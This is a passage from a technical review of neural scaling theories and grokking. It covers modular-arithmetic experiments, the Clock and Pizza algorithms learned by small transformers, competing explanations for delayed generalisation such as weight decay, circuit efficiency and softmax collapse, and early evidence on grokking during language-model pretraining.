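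*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to cases where developers run out of new text. Repeating a text adds no examples of rare skills that it lacks. The number of skills a model learns therefore depends on both its size and the amount of distinct text, and enlarging the model helps less when distinct text is scarce.

### Smooth loss without separate skills

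Other theories derive scaling laws from the statistics of language. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures two exponents in text. The first, γ, describes how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding text gets longer, and the second, β, describes how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. The predicted exponent for how loss falls with more training data is γ/(2β), which closely matches the loss curves of trained models. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives neural scaling from the power law in word frequencies, using the growth of vocabulary and information in longer texts.

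Neither theory relies on skills that a model learns all at once, so a smooth power law is not evidence for such skills. But these theories don't explain jumps on particular tasks, which the quantization model was designed to explain.

Some papers still divide what a network learns into skills, but don't assume that it learns each one in a single step. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses percolation theory to derive the power law in skill frequencies from how data points cluster, and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), transformers gradually learned useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

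### No agreed unit of skill

In the parity task, the researchers defined the skills themselves. For ordinary language, there is no agreed way to decide whether addition is one skill, one for each digit, or part of a broader skill. Michaud and colleagues had to choose the number of groups before sorting their tokens. Minniti and colleagues extracted 13 units from a transformer that writes numbers as words, but a finer setting of the same method gave 22. Arora and Goyal avoid defining a skill.

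The quantization model is hard to refute without a fixed definition of what counts as one skill. If the loss on a token drops once, the model's explanation is that the token needs one skill, and if the loss falls gradually, that it needs several. A stricter test would identify the skills in advance and check whether they appear at the predicted sizes across many seeds.

The same gap limits forecasting. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could predict when a skill will appear from how often it would help with the training text. But their method can find only skills the model already has, because it relies on tokens the model predicts correctly. Even with the right frequency, a forecast would give only an average training step, since Baherwani and colleagues found that models of the same size learned the same task at widely different steps.

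## Grokking in small networks: the experiments and the learned algorithm

In modular arithmetic, a researcher can state exactly what a network has to learn and test it on every possible question, whereas language has no agreed list of skills. The networks are also small enough to reverse-engineer, which gives researchers an unusually complete view of what happens inside a network before its accuracy jumps.

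### Filling in a table of answers

Power and colleagues took an operation such as division modulo 97, wrote out the full table of answers, and trained a transformer on a random part of it. The network then had to fill in the blanks, which they compare to solving a Sudoku puzzle. In modular division, x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 2 × 5 is 10, which wraps round to 3. The table for 97 has 9,312 entries. Each number was a separate token with no visible digits, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4, and the network had to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone.

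The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. In the division run, it took about a thousand steps to fit half the table and close to a million to generalise to the rest. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000. The test loss rose from about step 100 until then, so the network was overfitting.

This run used no weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Power and colleagues left it out, and allowed ten times their usual number of steps, to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay. On a task about combining rearrangements of five objects, it more than halved the data the network needed compared with most of the other training methods they tried.

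Networks also tended to need less data for operations where the order of the two numbers made no difference, such as x + y, than for those where it did, such as x − y. On x³ + xy² + y, they memorised the training equations but never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

### Less data, longer delay

On the rearrangement task, Power and colleagues found that removing 1 per cent of the table from the training set lengthened the median time to 99 per cent test accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. They measured this over seven seeds, with training sets of about 25 to 30 per cent of the table. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent would make the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed, and the networks still reached 100 per cent test accuracy in the end. With more data, training and test accuracy rose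 more closely together.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a similar pattern for addition modulo 113. Their networks generalised without a delay when trained on 60 per cent or more of the addition table. They grokked when trained on 30 to 50 per cent, and had not generalised after 40,000 steps when trained on 10 or 20 per cent. The delay also disappeared when the researchers used 30 per cent of the much larger table for addition modulo 401, so the number of examples matters as well as the share.

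Test loss can also drop suddenly without lagging behind training loss. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to continue repeated sequences, which is what induction heads do. When every batch contained new sequences, training and test loss dropped sharply together. When the network instead trained repeatedly on the same 512 sequences, it fitted them first and generalised later. Grokking therefore seems to need both an ability that the network learns abruptly and a training set small enough to memorise.

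The same contrast appeared in five-digit addition. The network grokked when it had only 700 examples. It did not grok when it had an endless supply of new sums, but its average loss had several small bumps, each caused by a sudden drop in the loss on one digit of the answer.

### How the network adds

Power and colleagues had noticed that, in a network trained on modular addition, the output weights for the different numbers formed a rough circle. Nanda and colleagues worked out why. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, with weight decay, and examined its weights and internal values. It had learned the following method:

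1. The embedding table turns each number a into two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. This places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Different values of k, called frequencies, put them in a different order.
2. The middle layers combine the values for a and b into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using two identities from trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
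   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, its highest value, when c is the right answer.
4. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores. The answer with the highest total wins.

An ordinary clock provides a small example, with 12 in place of 113 and k equal to 1, so that each hour is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, start with their angles, 300 and 90 degrees. The cosine and sine of 300 degrees are 0.5 and −0.866, and those of 90 degrees are 0 and 1. The identities give:

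cosine of the sum = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sine of the sum = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is the position of 1 on the clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. The network finds this answer by scoring every candidate, without reading off the angle. The candidate 1 gets the highest score, 1. Its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, 4 gets 0, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

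With 113 numbers on the circle, one frequency cannot clearly separate the right answer from some of the wrong ones. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies. The table shows each frequency's score for the right answer and two wrong ones, calculated from the formula in step 3.

| Frequency (k) | Right answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
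| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores almost as well as the right one. Adding frequency 35 lowers that answer's score sharply, but an answer that is wrong by 16 still scores almost as well as the right one. Adding frequency 52 lowers that score too.

Step 2 requires multiplication, which attention heads can do because they multiply the information they take from a token by an attention weight. In this network, both the information and the weight varied as waves. Two of the four heads multiplied waves of a single frequency, while the other two mainly amplified the waves. Of the 512 neurons in the next layer, 433 each responded almost entirely to one frequency.

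Nanda and colleagues then checked the explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs greatly increased the loss. Removing all the other frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent, so those frequencies were only noise. Four more networks with different seeds had learned the same method, using different sets of three or four frequencies.

### The circuit grows before accuracy jumps

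Once they knew the finished circuit, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier points in training. A quantity that tracks a mechanism as it forms is a progress measure. They defined two:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the network's outputs. It shows how well the circuit would do by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the researchers remove the five frequencies and keep everything else. Memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, so they survive this almost intact. If excluded loss rises, the network is relying less on memorised answers and more on the circuit.

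The two measures divided training into three phases. Each step used the whole training set.

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Flat | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

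The training and test losses barely moved for 8,000 steps while the circuit grew. The test loss dropped only in the third phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit. Accuracy therefore jumped at the end of a gradual change inside the network, although restricted loss also fell faster once the jump began.

Schaeffer and colleagues could reveal hidden progress in GPT-3's arithmetic just by giving partial credit. Here, test loss stayed high throughout circuit formation even though it is a continuous score, so the researchers had to separate the circuit's contribution from the rest of the output to see the progress.

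Memorised answers and a general rule can also coexist permanently in a network. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained networks on modular addition after replacing 35 per cent of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the networks memorised the false answers and still got nearly all the test sums right. Some neurons had weights that formed regular waves, while others had irregular weights. When the researchers deleted the irregular neurons, the network lost the false answers but kept the rule, and deleting the regular neurons had the opposite effect.

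Later studies also found the structure before the jump. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeated the analysis for 113 numbers and found parts of the circuit in place before the sharp drop in test loss. Chan and Nanda also worked on the original study, so this was not an independent check. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) extends the analysis to modular multiplication, using 60 networks with saved checkpoints. For two of the three moduli, the learned structure was visible while test accuracy was still on its plateau. An earlier version of that paper described such a signal on modular addition as a causal precursor of grokking, but the new version replaces that description.

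These measures are much less useful for forecasting. Restricted and excluded loss depend on the frequencies the network ends up using, which Nanda and colleagues read from the finished network. They mention a variant that checks all 56 possible frequencies, but even that requires knowing that the solution will consist of waves. They also could not calculate when the drop would come. All five of their main runs finished memorising after about 1,400 steps, but the later phases came at different times.

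### A second algorithm for the same task

Two networks with perfect accuracy may work in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one standard and one with fixed attention weights. The standard network used the method described above, which they call the Clock. The network with fixed attention also placed the numbers on a circle, but used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

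The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions and checks which slice of the circle it falls in. On an ordinary clock, 10 and 3 sum to 1, as do 12 and 1, and both pairs have their midpoint at 15 degrees. In general, all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so a network can learn which answer goes with each line. This method avoids the multiplication in step 2 and needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers can easily compute.

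The weakness is that a midpoint near the centre gives little information. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is 0.97 of the way from the centre to the edge, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 of the way. Pairs of opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, all have their midpoint exactly at the centre, although their sums differ. The score for each answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero for opposite numbers.

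The network compensates for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. It got 33 per cent of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91 per cent when they kept three. On each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

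They then trained many networks with settings between these two. Stronger attention made the Clock more likely and wider layers made the Pizza more likely, with a sharp boundary between them. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 12 per cent or less of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different solutions are versions of one more abstract method. Even so, a progress measure built for one network may not detect the circuit in another, and accuracy alone does not show which solution a network uses.

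### How reliably networks grok

Most of the early studies used only a few seeds for each setting. Larger studies from 2026 show that grokking is common in these tasks but depends heavily on the settings. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained simple networks without attention on modular addition and division under 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 (83 per cent) reached 95 per cent test accuracy within 150,000 steps. Kataria counts all of these as grokking, though in some the delay was as short as 100 steps. The time to generalise, T, followed an approximate formula:

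T ∝ H^-0.27 × D^-2.04 × η^-0.50 × λ^-0.64

H is the width of the network, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the time by about three quarters, while doubling the width cuts it by only about a sixth.

The formula underestimates how much longer generalisation takes when a very small training set shrinks further. It implies that training on 29 per cent of the table instead of 30 lengthens the wait by 7 per cent, but Power and colleagues measured an increase of 40 to 50 per cent on the rearrangement task. One likely reason is that Kataria fitted the formula only to runs that generalised within the time allowed, which excluded the slowest.

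Nearly all runs with a weight decay of 1 or more generalised, compared with fewer than 60 per cent at 0.1. Kataria suggests that with weak weight decay a network may stay in its memorised state however long it trains. Runs of 150,000 steps are too short to establish this, because Power and colleagues' division run, which had no weight decay, was still far from perfect at that point. However, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a substitute for it, such as randomly switching off neurons during training.

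Apparent effects of a network's design, such as its depth, can come from its training settings. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks on 20 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97, with five seeds per setting. Four of the five two-layer networks grokked, after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, but none of the four-layer ones did. Weight decay was too strong for the four-layer networks even to fit their training data. When Manir and Rupa doubled the width of the four-layer network, tripled the learning rate and cut weight decay to a quarter, all five seeds grokked. Transformers and simpler networks also had similar average delays, of 50,800 and 45,600 steps, once each had suitable settings.

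Even rounding errors can decide whether a run generalises. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10. Changing the number of CPU threads changes the order in which numbers are added, which slightly changes the rounding. When Ootani used four threads instead of one, 49 of 300 seeds switched between success and failure, though the total number of successes only changed from 74 to 81. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the totals were 86 and 85. In an earlier test with too few seeds, the success rates were 45 and 95 per cent, which looked like a large effect of the GPU.

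Ootani's test for grokking was loose, however. A run counted if its test accuracy ever reached 70 per cent, and the full table has only 100 sums, 80 of which were used for training, so a few lucky answers could lift a run to that threshold. The networks also generalised soon after they began to fit the training data, so the experiment is better evidence of how fragile generalisation is in a very small network than of what controls a long delay.

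A follow-up, *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026), used larger networks and a stricter test, in which a run had to reach 70 per cent on two consecutive checks. Ootani trained networks with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters from scratch, with 12 seeds per setting. With a weight decay of 0.1, every network of every size learned ordinary addition modulo 10. With 0.01, 10 of the 12 smallest networks succeeded, compared with 8 of the middle size and 1 of the largest. Weight decay that is too weak can delay learning as well as prevent it, so longer training might have closed some of that gap.

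The larger networks also did worse on a harder version of the task, in which five of the ten digits stood for different values on the two sides of the plus sign. Seven of the smallest networks learned it, compared with two of the middle-sized ones and none of the largest. No more than one in twelve of the largest networks learned it even with lower learning rates or, in a separate test, three times as much training.

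## Why generalisation comes late: explanations of grokking and their tests

A network that groks eventually learns a general rule, so its architecture must be able to represent one. An explanation of the delay must account for why the network memorises the training answers first and what keeps changing its weights after training accuracy is perfect. Most proposed explanations rely mainly on weight decay, but some networks grok without it.

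### Weights that start too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights, measured by their norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). They trained networks at many different norms, rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm fixed. Training loss plotted against the norm was L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. Test loss was U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm, w_c.

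A network whose starting norm w0 is well above w_c soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training data but generalises badly. The training loss is then almost flat, so only weight decay still moves the weights. If it shrinks them by a fraction γ per step, the norm reaches w_c after

t ≈ ln(w0/w_c)/γ

If the norm starts three times too large and γ is 0.001, this takes about 1,100 steps. With a tenth of the weight decay, it takes 11,000.

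On this account, enlarging the starting weights should cause grokking, and holding the norm near w_c should remove it. Liu and colleagues tested both predictions. They enlarged the starting weights and used small training sets, which induced grokking in networks that classified handwritten digits, judged film reviews and predicted a property of molecules. With starting weights six times their usual size, the film-review network fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000 steps, and then gradually. On modular addition, fixing the norm at 0.8 times its standard starting value made training and test accuracy rise almost together.

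A network can grok modular addition without enlarged starting weights. Its weight norm rises while it memorises, then falls below its starting value as it generalises. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents the numbers. If the numbers are arranged randomly, the later layers have to tell apart about p² pairs for modulus p. Once the numbers are in a useful order, those layers only have to tell apart about p sums, which takes smaller weights. Images of digits need less reorganisation, because a network can classify most of them correctly from the raw pixels.

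The molecule experiment used no weight decay, so something else must have moved the network towards generalisation. The predicted effect of weight decay also varies in size between experiments. In Liu and colleagues' transformers, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude. Kataria's fit to 297 runs gave a weaker relationship, with an exponent of −0.64 instead of −1, though it left out the slowest runs. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found almost no effect in a network with one hidden layer, which reached 95 per cent test accuracy after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1.

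### Competition between two circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compares the efficiency of a circuit that memorises answers with that of one that applies the general rule. One circuit is more efficient than another if it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, because it has more answers to store, but the general circuit does not. The network learns the memorising circuit first because it forms faster. Weight decay then favours the more efficient circuit, and the general one gradually takes over.

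Suppose memorising takes one unit of weight per 100 examples and the rule takes 10 units in total. With more than 1,000 examples, the rule needs less weight than memorising, so the network should grok. Varma and colleagues call this threshold, below which memorising needs less weight, the critical dataset size.

This predicts an effect they call ungrokking. If a network that has learned the rule continues training on a dataset below the critical size, it should return to memorising and its test accuracy should fall. They trained networks to 100 per cent accuracy on full tables of modular arithmetic and other operations, then for 100,000 more steps on part of each table, and saw this happen. If generalisation came late only because the rule takes time to discover, a network that had already found the rule should not lose it.

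Varma and colleagues also predicted semi-grokking, in which a network reaches only middling test accuracy. Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network may settle on a mixture of them. One such run levelled off at about 70 per cent with roughly 2,000 examples. But ungrokking runs ended at 70 per cent with only 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas both effects should occur at about the same dataset size if there is a single critical size. Varma and colleagues concluded that the idea of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training also affect which circuits a network finds.

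Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but not why the rule forms more slowly. In Doshi and colleagues' experiment, networks trained without weight decay kept their memorised false answers alongside the correct rule, which fits the idea that weight decay removes the less efficient circuit.

### Features that change late

In lazy training, a network fits its training data while its weights barely move. Its internal features stay much as they were at the random start, and training mainly changes how the network combines them. In rich training, the features themselves change. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) proposed that grokking is a late move from lazy to rich training. In their account, the starting features are good enough to fit the training examples, but the network has to learn better ones before it can generalise.

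In the main test of this idea, Kumar and colleagues could induce or remove grokking in polynomial regression, digit classification and modular addition by adjusting how lazy a network was (described in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026). *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) lists this work among the demonstrations that grokking can occur without weight decay.

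Pracher and colleagues asked what keeps changing the features when every training answer is already right. Perfect accuracy only means that the correct answer has the highest score. The scores themselves can still miss their targets, because weight decay pulls them towards zero. In a network with one hidden layer and squared-error loss, the share of a pattern that remains unlearned after the initial fit is

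2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

Here λ is the weight decay, rescaled to match the loss, and Λ is how strongly the network's current features respond to the pattern. If λ is 0.01, 2 per cent of a pattern with Λ = 1 remains unlearned, compared with 50 per cent of a pattern with Λ = 0.02. Patterns that the starting features represent poorly therefore leave the largest relative errors. In modular addition, the useful patterns are waves, and the remaining error slowly strengthens them. A held-out answer becomes correct when the waves are strong enough for it to score higher than the other answers. If many answers become correct at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though the features grew smoothly.

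The theory predicts a delay inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 simple networks and 1,890 transformers on addition modulo 23, varying both settings. The timing followed the prediction in both types of model, and too much weight decay prevented generalisation. In a separate run, wave patterns continued to sharpen after training accuracy levelled off.

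However, they assumed that the remaining error strengthens the useful features, and they fitted the theory's constants to the same boundaries the theory was meant to explain. They also point out that the inverse relationship is not evidence of feature learning, because models whose features never change show it too.

### A proof for linear regression

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of fixed features and uses weight decay. When the model has more features than training examples, some changes to the weights have no effect on the training predictions. Gradient descent can therefore fit the training data while leaving part of the random starting weights in place, and this part distorts predictions on new inputs. Weight decay shrinks it slowly, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step,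 where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay.

They proved that the model fits its training data early, that its test error stays high long afterwards, and that the test error eventually becomes small. For normally distributed features with variance 1/m, the bounds are

t1 ≤ n × ln(14mν²/ε)/(2ηc)

t2 ≥ ln((m − n)ν²/(8mε))/(2.02ηλ)

- t1 is the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t2 is the first at which the test error is no more than ε.
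- n is the number of examples, m the number of features and ν² the variance of the starting weights.
- c measures how well the examples cover the direction they cover least. Formally, it is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature matrix multiplied by its own transpose.

Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 features, a starting variance of 1, a learning rate of 1 and an error threshold of 0.01. A standard approximation gives c ≈ 0.47. The bound on t1 is then 100 × 14.15/0.94, or about 1,500 steps. For a weight decay of 0.0001, the bound on t2 is 2.42/0.000202, or about 12,000 steps.

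| Weight decay | Training error below 0.01 after at most | Test error above 0.01 for at least | Guaranteed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,500 steps | 1,200 steps | None |
| 0.0001 | 1,500 steps | 12,000 steps | 10,500 steps |
| 0.00001 | 1,500 steps | 120,000 steps | 118,000 steps |

Larger starting weights also lengthen the delay. At a weight decay of 0.0001, multiplying their variance by ten adds about 11,400 steps to the bound on t2 but only about 250 to the bound on t1. The times measured in simulations followed the same trends.

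Generalisation in this example involves very little learning. The target weights have a norm of 1, so a model that always answered zero would have a test error of only 0.001, well below the threshold. The test error falls mainly because weight decay erases the random starting weights. The general theorem also covers stricter thresholds, but it then guarantees eventual generalisation only if the number of examples grows as 1/ε². The test error in these regressions declines smoothly. A plateau appeared only when Xu and colleagues scored each prediction as right or wrong using a cutoff, which is the scoring effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

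Researchers have also seen grokking in logistic regression and Gaussian processes, neither of which has layers. Recursive feature machines, which learn features without gradient descent, grok on modular arithmetic. A complete explanation of grokking therefore can't depend on neural networks.

### A law for the length of the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, apply similar reasoning to neural networks. Let V_mem be the squared norm when a network has memorised its training data, and V_post the squared norm after it generalises. Up to a constant factor, the delay is

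ln(V_mem/V_post)/γ

The rate γ is ηλ for plain gradient descent and at least ηλ for AdamW, the usual optimiser in grokking experiments. The formula has the same form as Liu and colleagues', since squaring the norm only doubles the logarithm. Truong and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds under stated assumptions. The ratio of squared norms in their experiments ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. If γ is 0.001 and the constant factor is 1, the delay is between 2,000 and 3,400 steps.

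Across 293 runs, the delay before generalisation was close to inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate. The theory also requires the memorised solution to have larger weights than the general one. On an odd-or-even parity task, the weights grew instead, and none of the 15 runs had a delay.

The derivation assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near the memorised solution. Under the paper's condition for this, the width must be well above 2,000, but the networks in its experiments had a width of 128. The paper argues that the condition is stricter than necessary, because exponential curves fitted the shrinking norms almost perfectly.

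Mehendale and Chopra's transformers are harder to reconcile with the law. Every run used an ηλ of 0.001, and all 29 runs that grokked had memorised their training data within 250 steps, but they reached 95 per cent test accuracy anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. Under the law, the range of norm ratios that Truong and colleagues measured would change the delay by a factor of only 1.7. Weight decay would have reduced the starting weights to 2 per cent of their size by step 4,000, before any of the networks reached that accuracy. Most of the delay must therefore have another cause, such as the slow formation of the general circuit.

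### Delays without weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob analysed a model that groks even without weight decay. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, a core feature equal to the label times a small constant, and noise features unrelated to the label. When there are nearly as many noise features as examples, chance correlations let the model fit most of the training labels quickly. The core feature's weight is the product of two parameters, so it grows slowly while it is small.

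The core coefficient measures how much the core feature contributes to the answer, and equals 1 when it does all the work. If it starts at θ0 and must reach δ for the desired test accuracy, the time required without weight decay is approximately

T ≈ ln[(1 − θ0)δ/(θ0(1 − δ))]/(2s(1 − r))

Here r is the number of noise features divided by the number of examples, and T is the number of steps times the learning rate. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and s = 0.01, the logarithm is divided by 0.002. Reaching 95 per cent test accuracy requires a coefficient of about 0.83. If the coefficient starts at 0.01, the logarithm is 6.19 and T is about 3,100. A signal ten times as strong cuts T to about 310.

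Weight decay slows generalisation in this model because it also shrinks the useful coefficient. A weight decay of 0.0001 lengthens the wait for generalisation from 3,100 to about 3,900, and at 0.001 the model never reaches 95 per cent. Simulations matched these predictions. The model is simpler than modular addition in one important respect, because the useful feature is already in the data, so the network does not have to discover it.

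Rounding errors may explain why other networks fail to grok without weight decay. Many networks use a function called softmax to turn their output scores into probabilities. Once such a network has fitted its training data, it can lower the loss further by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. In 32-bit arithmetic with two possible answers, the correct answer's probability rounds to exactly 1 when its score is about 17 higher than the other's. The loss on that example is then zero and produces no further updates, so learning stops if this happens on every training example.

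Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse. They tried two remedies, replacing softmax with a function that grows more slowly and removing the part of each update that only enlarges the weights, and each allowed networks to grok without weight decay. This could help explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks needed weight decay or a substitute, while Mehendale and Chopra's network with one hidden layer did not. That network was trained with squared error, so it had no softmax to collapse.

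### Whether falling rank is a cause or a symptom

The effective rank of a weight matrix is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. It often falls as a network groks, which suggests that weight decay simplifies the network until it generalises. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that validation loss dropped suddenly when the rank began to fall, which supports this view.

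Mehendale and Chopra measured the timing more closely by saving a checkpoint every 250 steps. In their transformers, the effective rank of the matrix feeding the middle layer fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95 per cent, whether the network grokked early or late. The fall began earlier, but in 28 of 29 runs only after test accuracy had passed 10 per cent. From step 4,000 onwards, rank fell by about 60 per cent in networks that grokked and by 15 to 23 per cent in those that only memorised.

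They then limited the rank from the start of training by writing the matrix as the product of two smaller ones. Factoring the matrix this way changes how the network learns even when the rank is unlimited, so they also trained a control in product form with no rank limit. The onset in the table is the step at which test accuracy reached 95 per cent.

| Limit on rank | Runs that grokked | Average onset among those runs |
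|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary matrix | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| None, product form | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,400 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |

The finished solution needs about 13 directions, so rank limits of 16 or more should leave room for it, but none of these limits made grokking happen earlier on average. When Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of the embedding table instead, 15 of 20 runs failed to grok. They conclude that falling rank is a sign of grokking rather than its cause.

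There is strong evidence that low rank alone does not make networks generalise earlier. The evidence against a modest benefit is weaker, because each setting had only five runs and the onset of generalisation varied by thousands of steps between them. Limiting rank from the start may also prevent a network from finding a solution that it could later compress. Another measure, the number of directions needed to keep the outputs nearly unchanged, fell while test accuracy was rising, at about the same time as the network lost its memorised answers, so some of the simplification is part of the transition.

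### Ways to shorten the delay

More training data, a fixed weight norm and moderate weight decay can all shorten or remove the delay. Other methods target the slow parts of learning directly. Gning and Dohmatob describe one that amplifies the slowly changing components of the gradient, and another, egalitarian gradient descent, that equalises the speed of learning across its main directions. Researchers have also transferred the embedding table from a weaker model that had only partly learned the task.

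Making a network generalise sooner does not by itself show why the delay occurred. Mehendale and Chopra wrote the first layer of a simple network as a product of two matrices. With no limit on rank, this reduced the onset of generalisation from about 12,500 steps to 1,700. With the rank limited to 64, it took 2,450 steps. The low-rank network generalised much sooner than the ordinary one, even though the rank limit slowed it down.

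### Which explanations agree, and what they can forecast

The accounts based on weight size, circuit efficiency and the norm-separation law are largely compatible. In all three, a network first finds a solution with large weights, and weight decay then moves it towards a general solution with smaller ones. Late feature learning can describe the same change in terms of the network's internal features, and Pracher and colleagues combine it with weight decay. Softmax collapse is another reason why learning may stop before the change is complete.

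The main conflict is over whether weight decay is necessary. Grokking also occurs in experiments without it, so shrinking weights cannot be the only cause. The accounts also disagree about how weight decay affects the delay. More of it brings generalisation forward in Liu and colleagues' formula but postpones it in Gning and Dohmatob's. Both can be right about their own models, because the delay comes from leftover starting weights in the first and from the slow growth of a useful feature in the second. A plot of training and test accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two causes.

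None of these explanations lets us predict from early training alone exactly when a network will generalise. Truong and colleagues come closest, forecasting the delay once the network has memorised its data. Over 60 seeds, their average error was 34.6 per cent, or about 3,500 steps for a delay of 10,000. Their law also includes the norm after generalisation, which can't be measured when the forecast is made, so it has to be estimated for a new task.

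Other early signals are less specific. One earlier study used oscillations early in the learning curve to predict grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested a measure of how closely a network's weights resemble single waves. It rose before grokking in nearly every successful transformer run, but it also rose in all seven runs that never grokked. It even rose in simple networks trained on random labels, where there was no rule to learn.

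## Whether grokking happens when large language models are pre-trained

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. The networks that grokked modular arithmetic trained repeatedly on the same few thousand equations, whereas a language model sees most of its text about once. On text that is new to the model, training loss and test loss are effectively the same, so one cannot improve long before the other. Researchers looking for grokking in pre-training therefore need substitutes for the training and test curves.

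### Strict and loose definitions

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a strict measure. It counts the passes through the data from when a network gets 99 per cent of its training examples right to when it gets 98 per cent of held-out examples right. A model size qualifies only if all ten seeds show a delay. The measure requires a fixed training set that the network can fit and a held-out set from the same task. Pre-training has neither, because the model trains on running text and researchers test it on benchmark questions.

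A looser definition of grokking counts any ability that improves long after some measure of training has levelled off. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens. They showed it 50 sequences of random tokens, repeated the start of one, and checked whether it copied the rest. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion.

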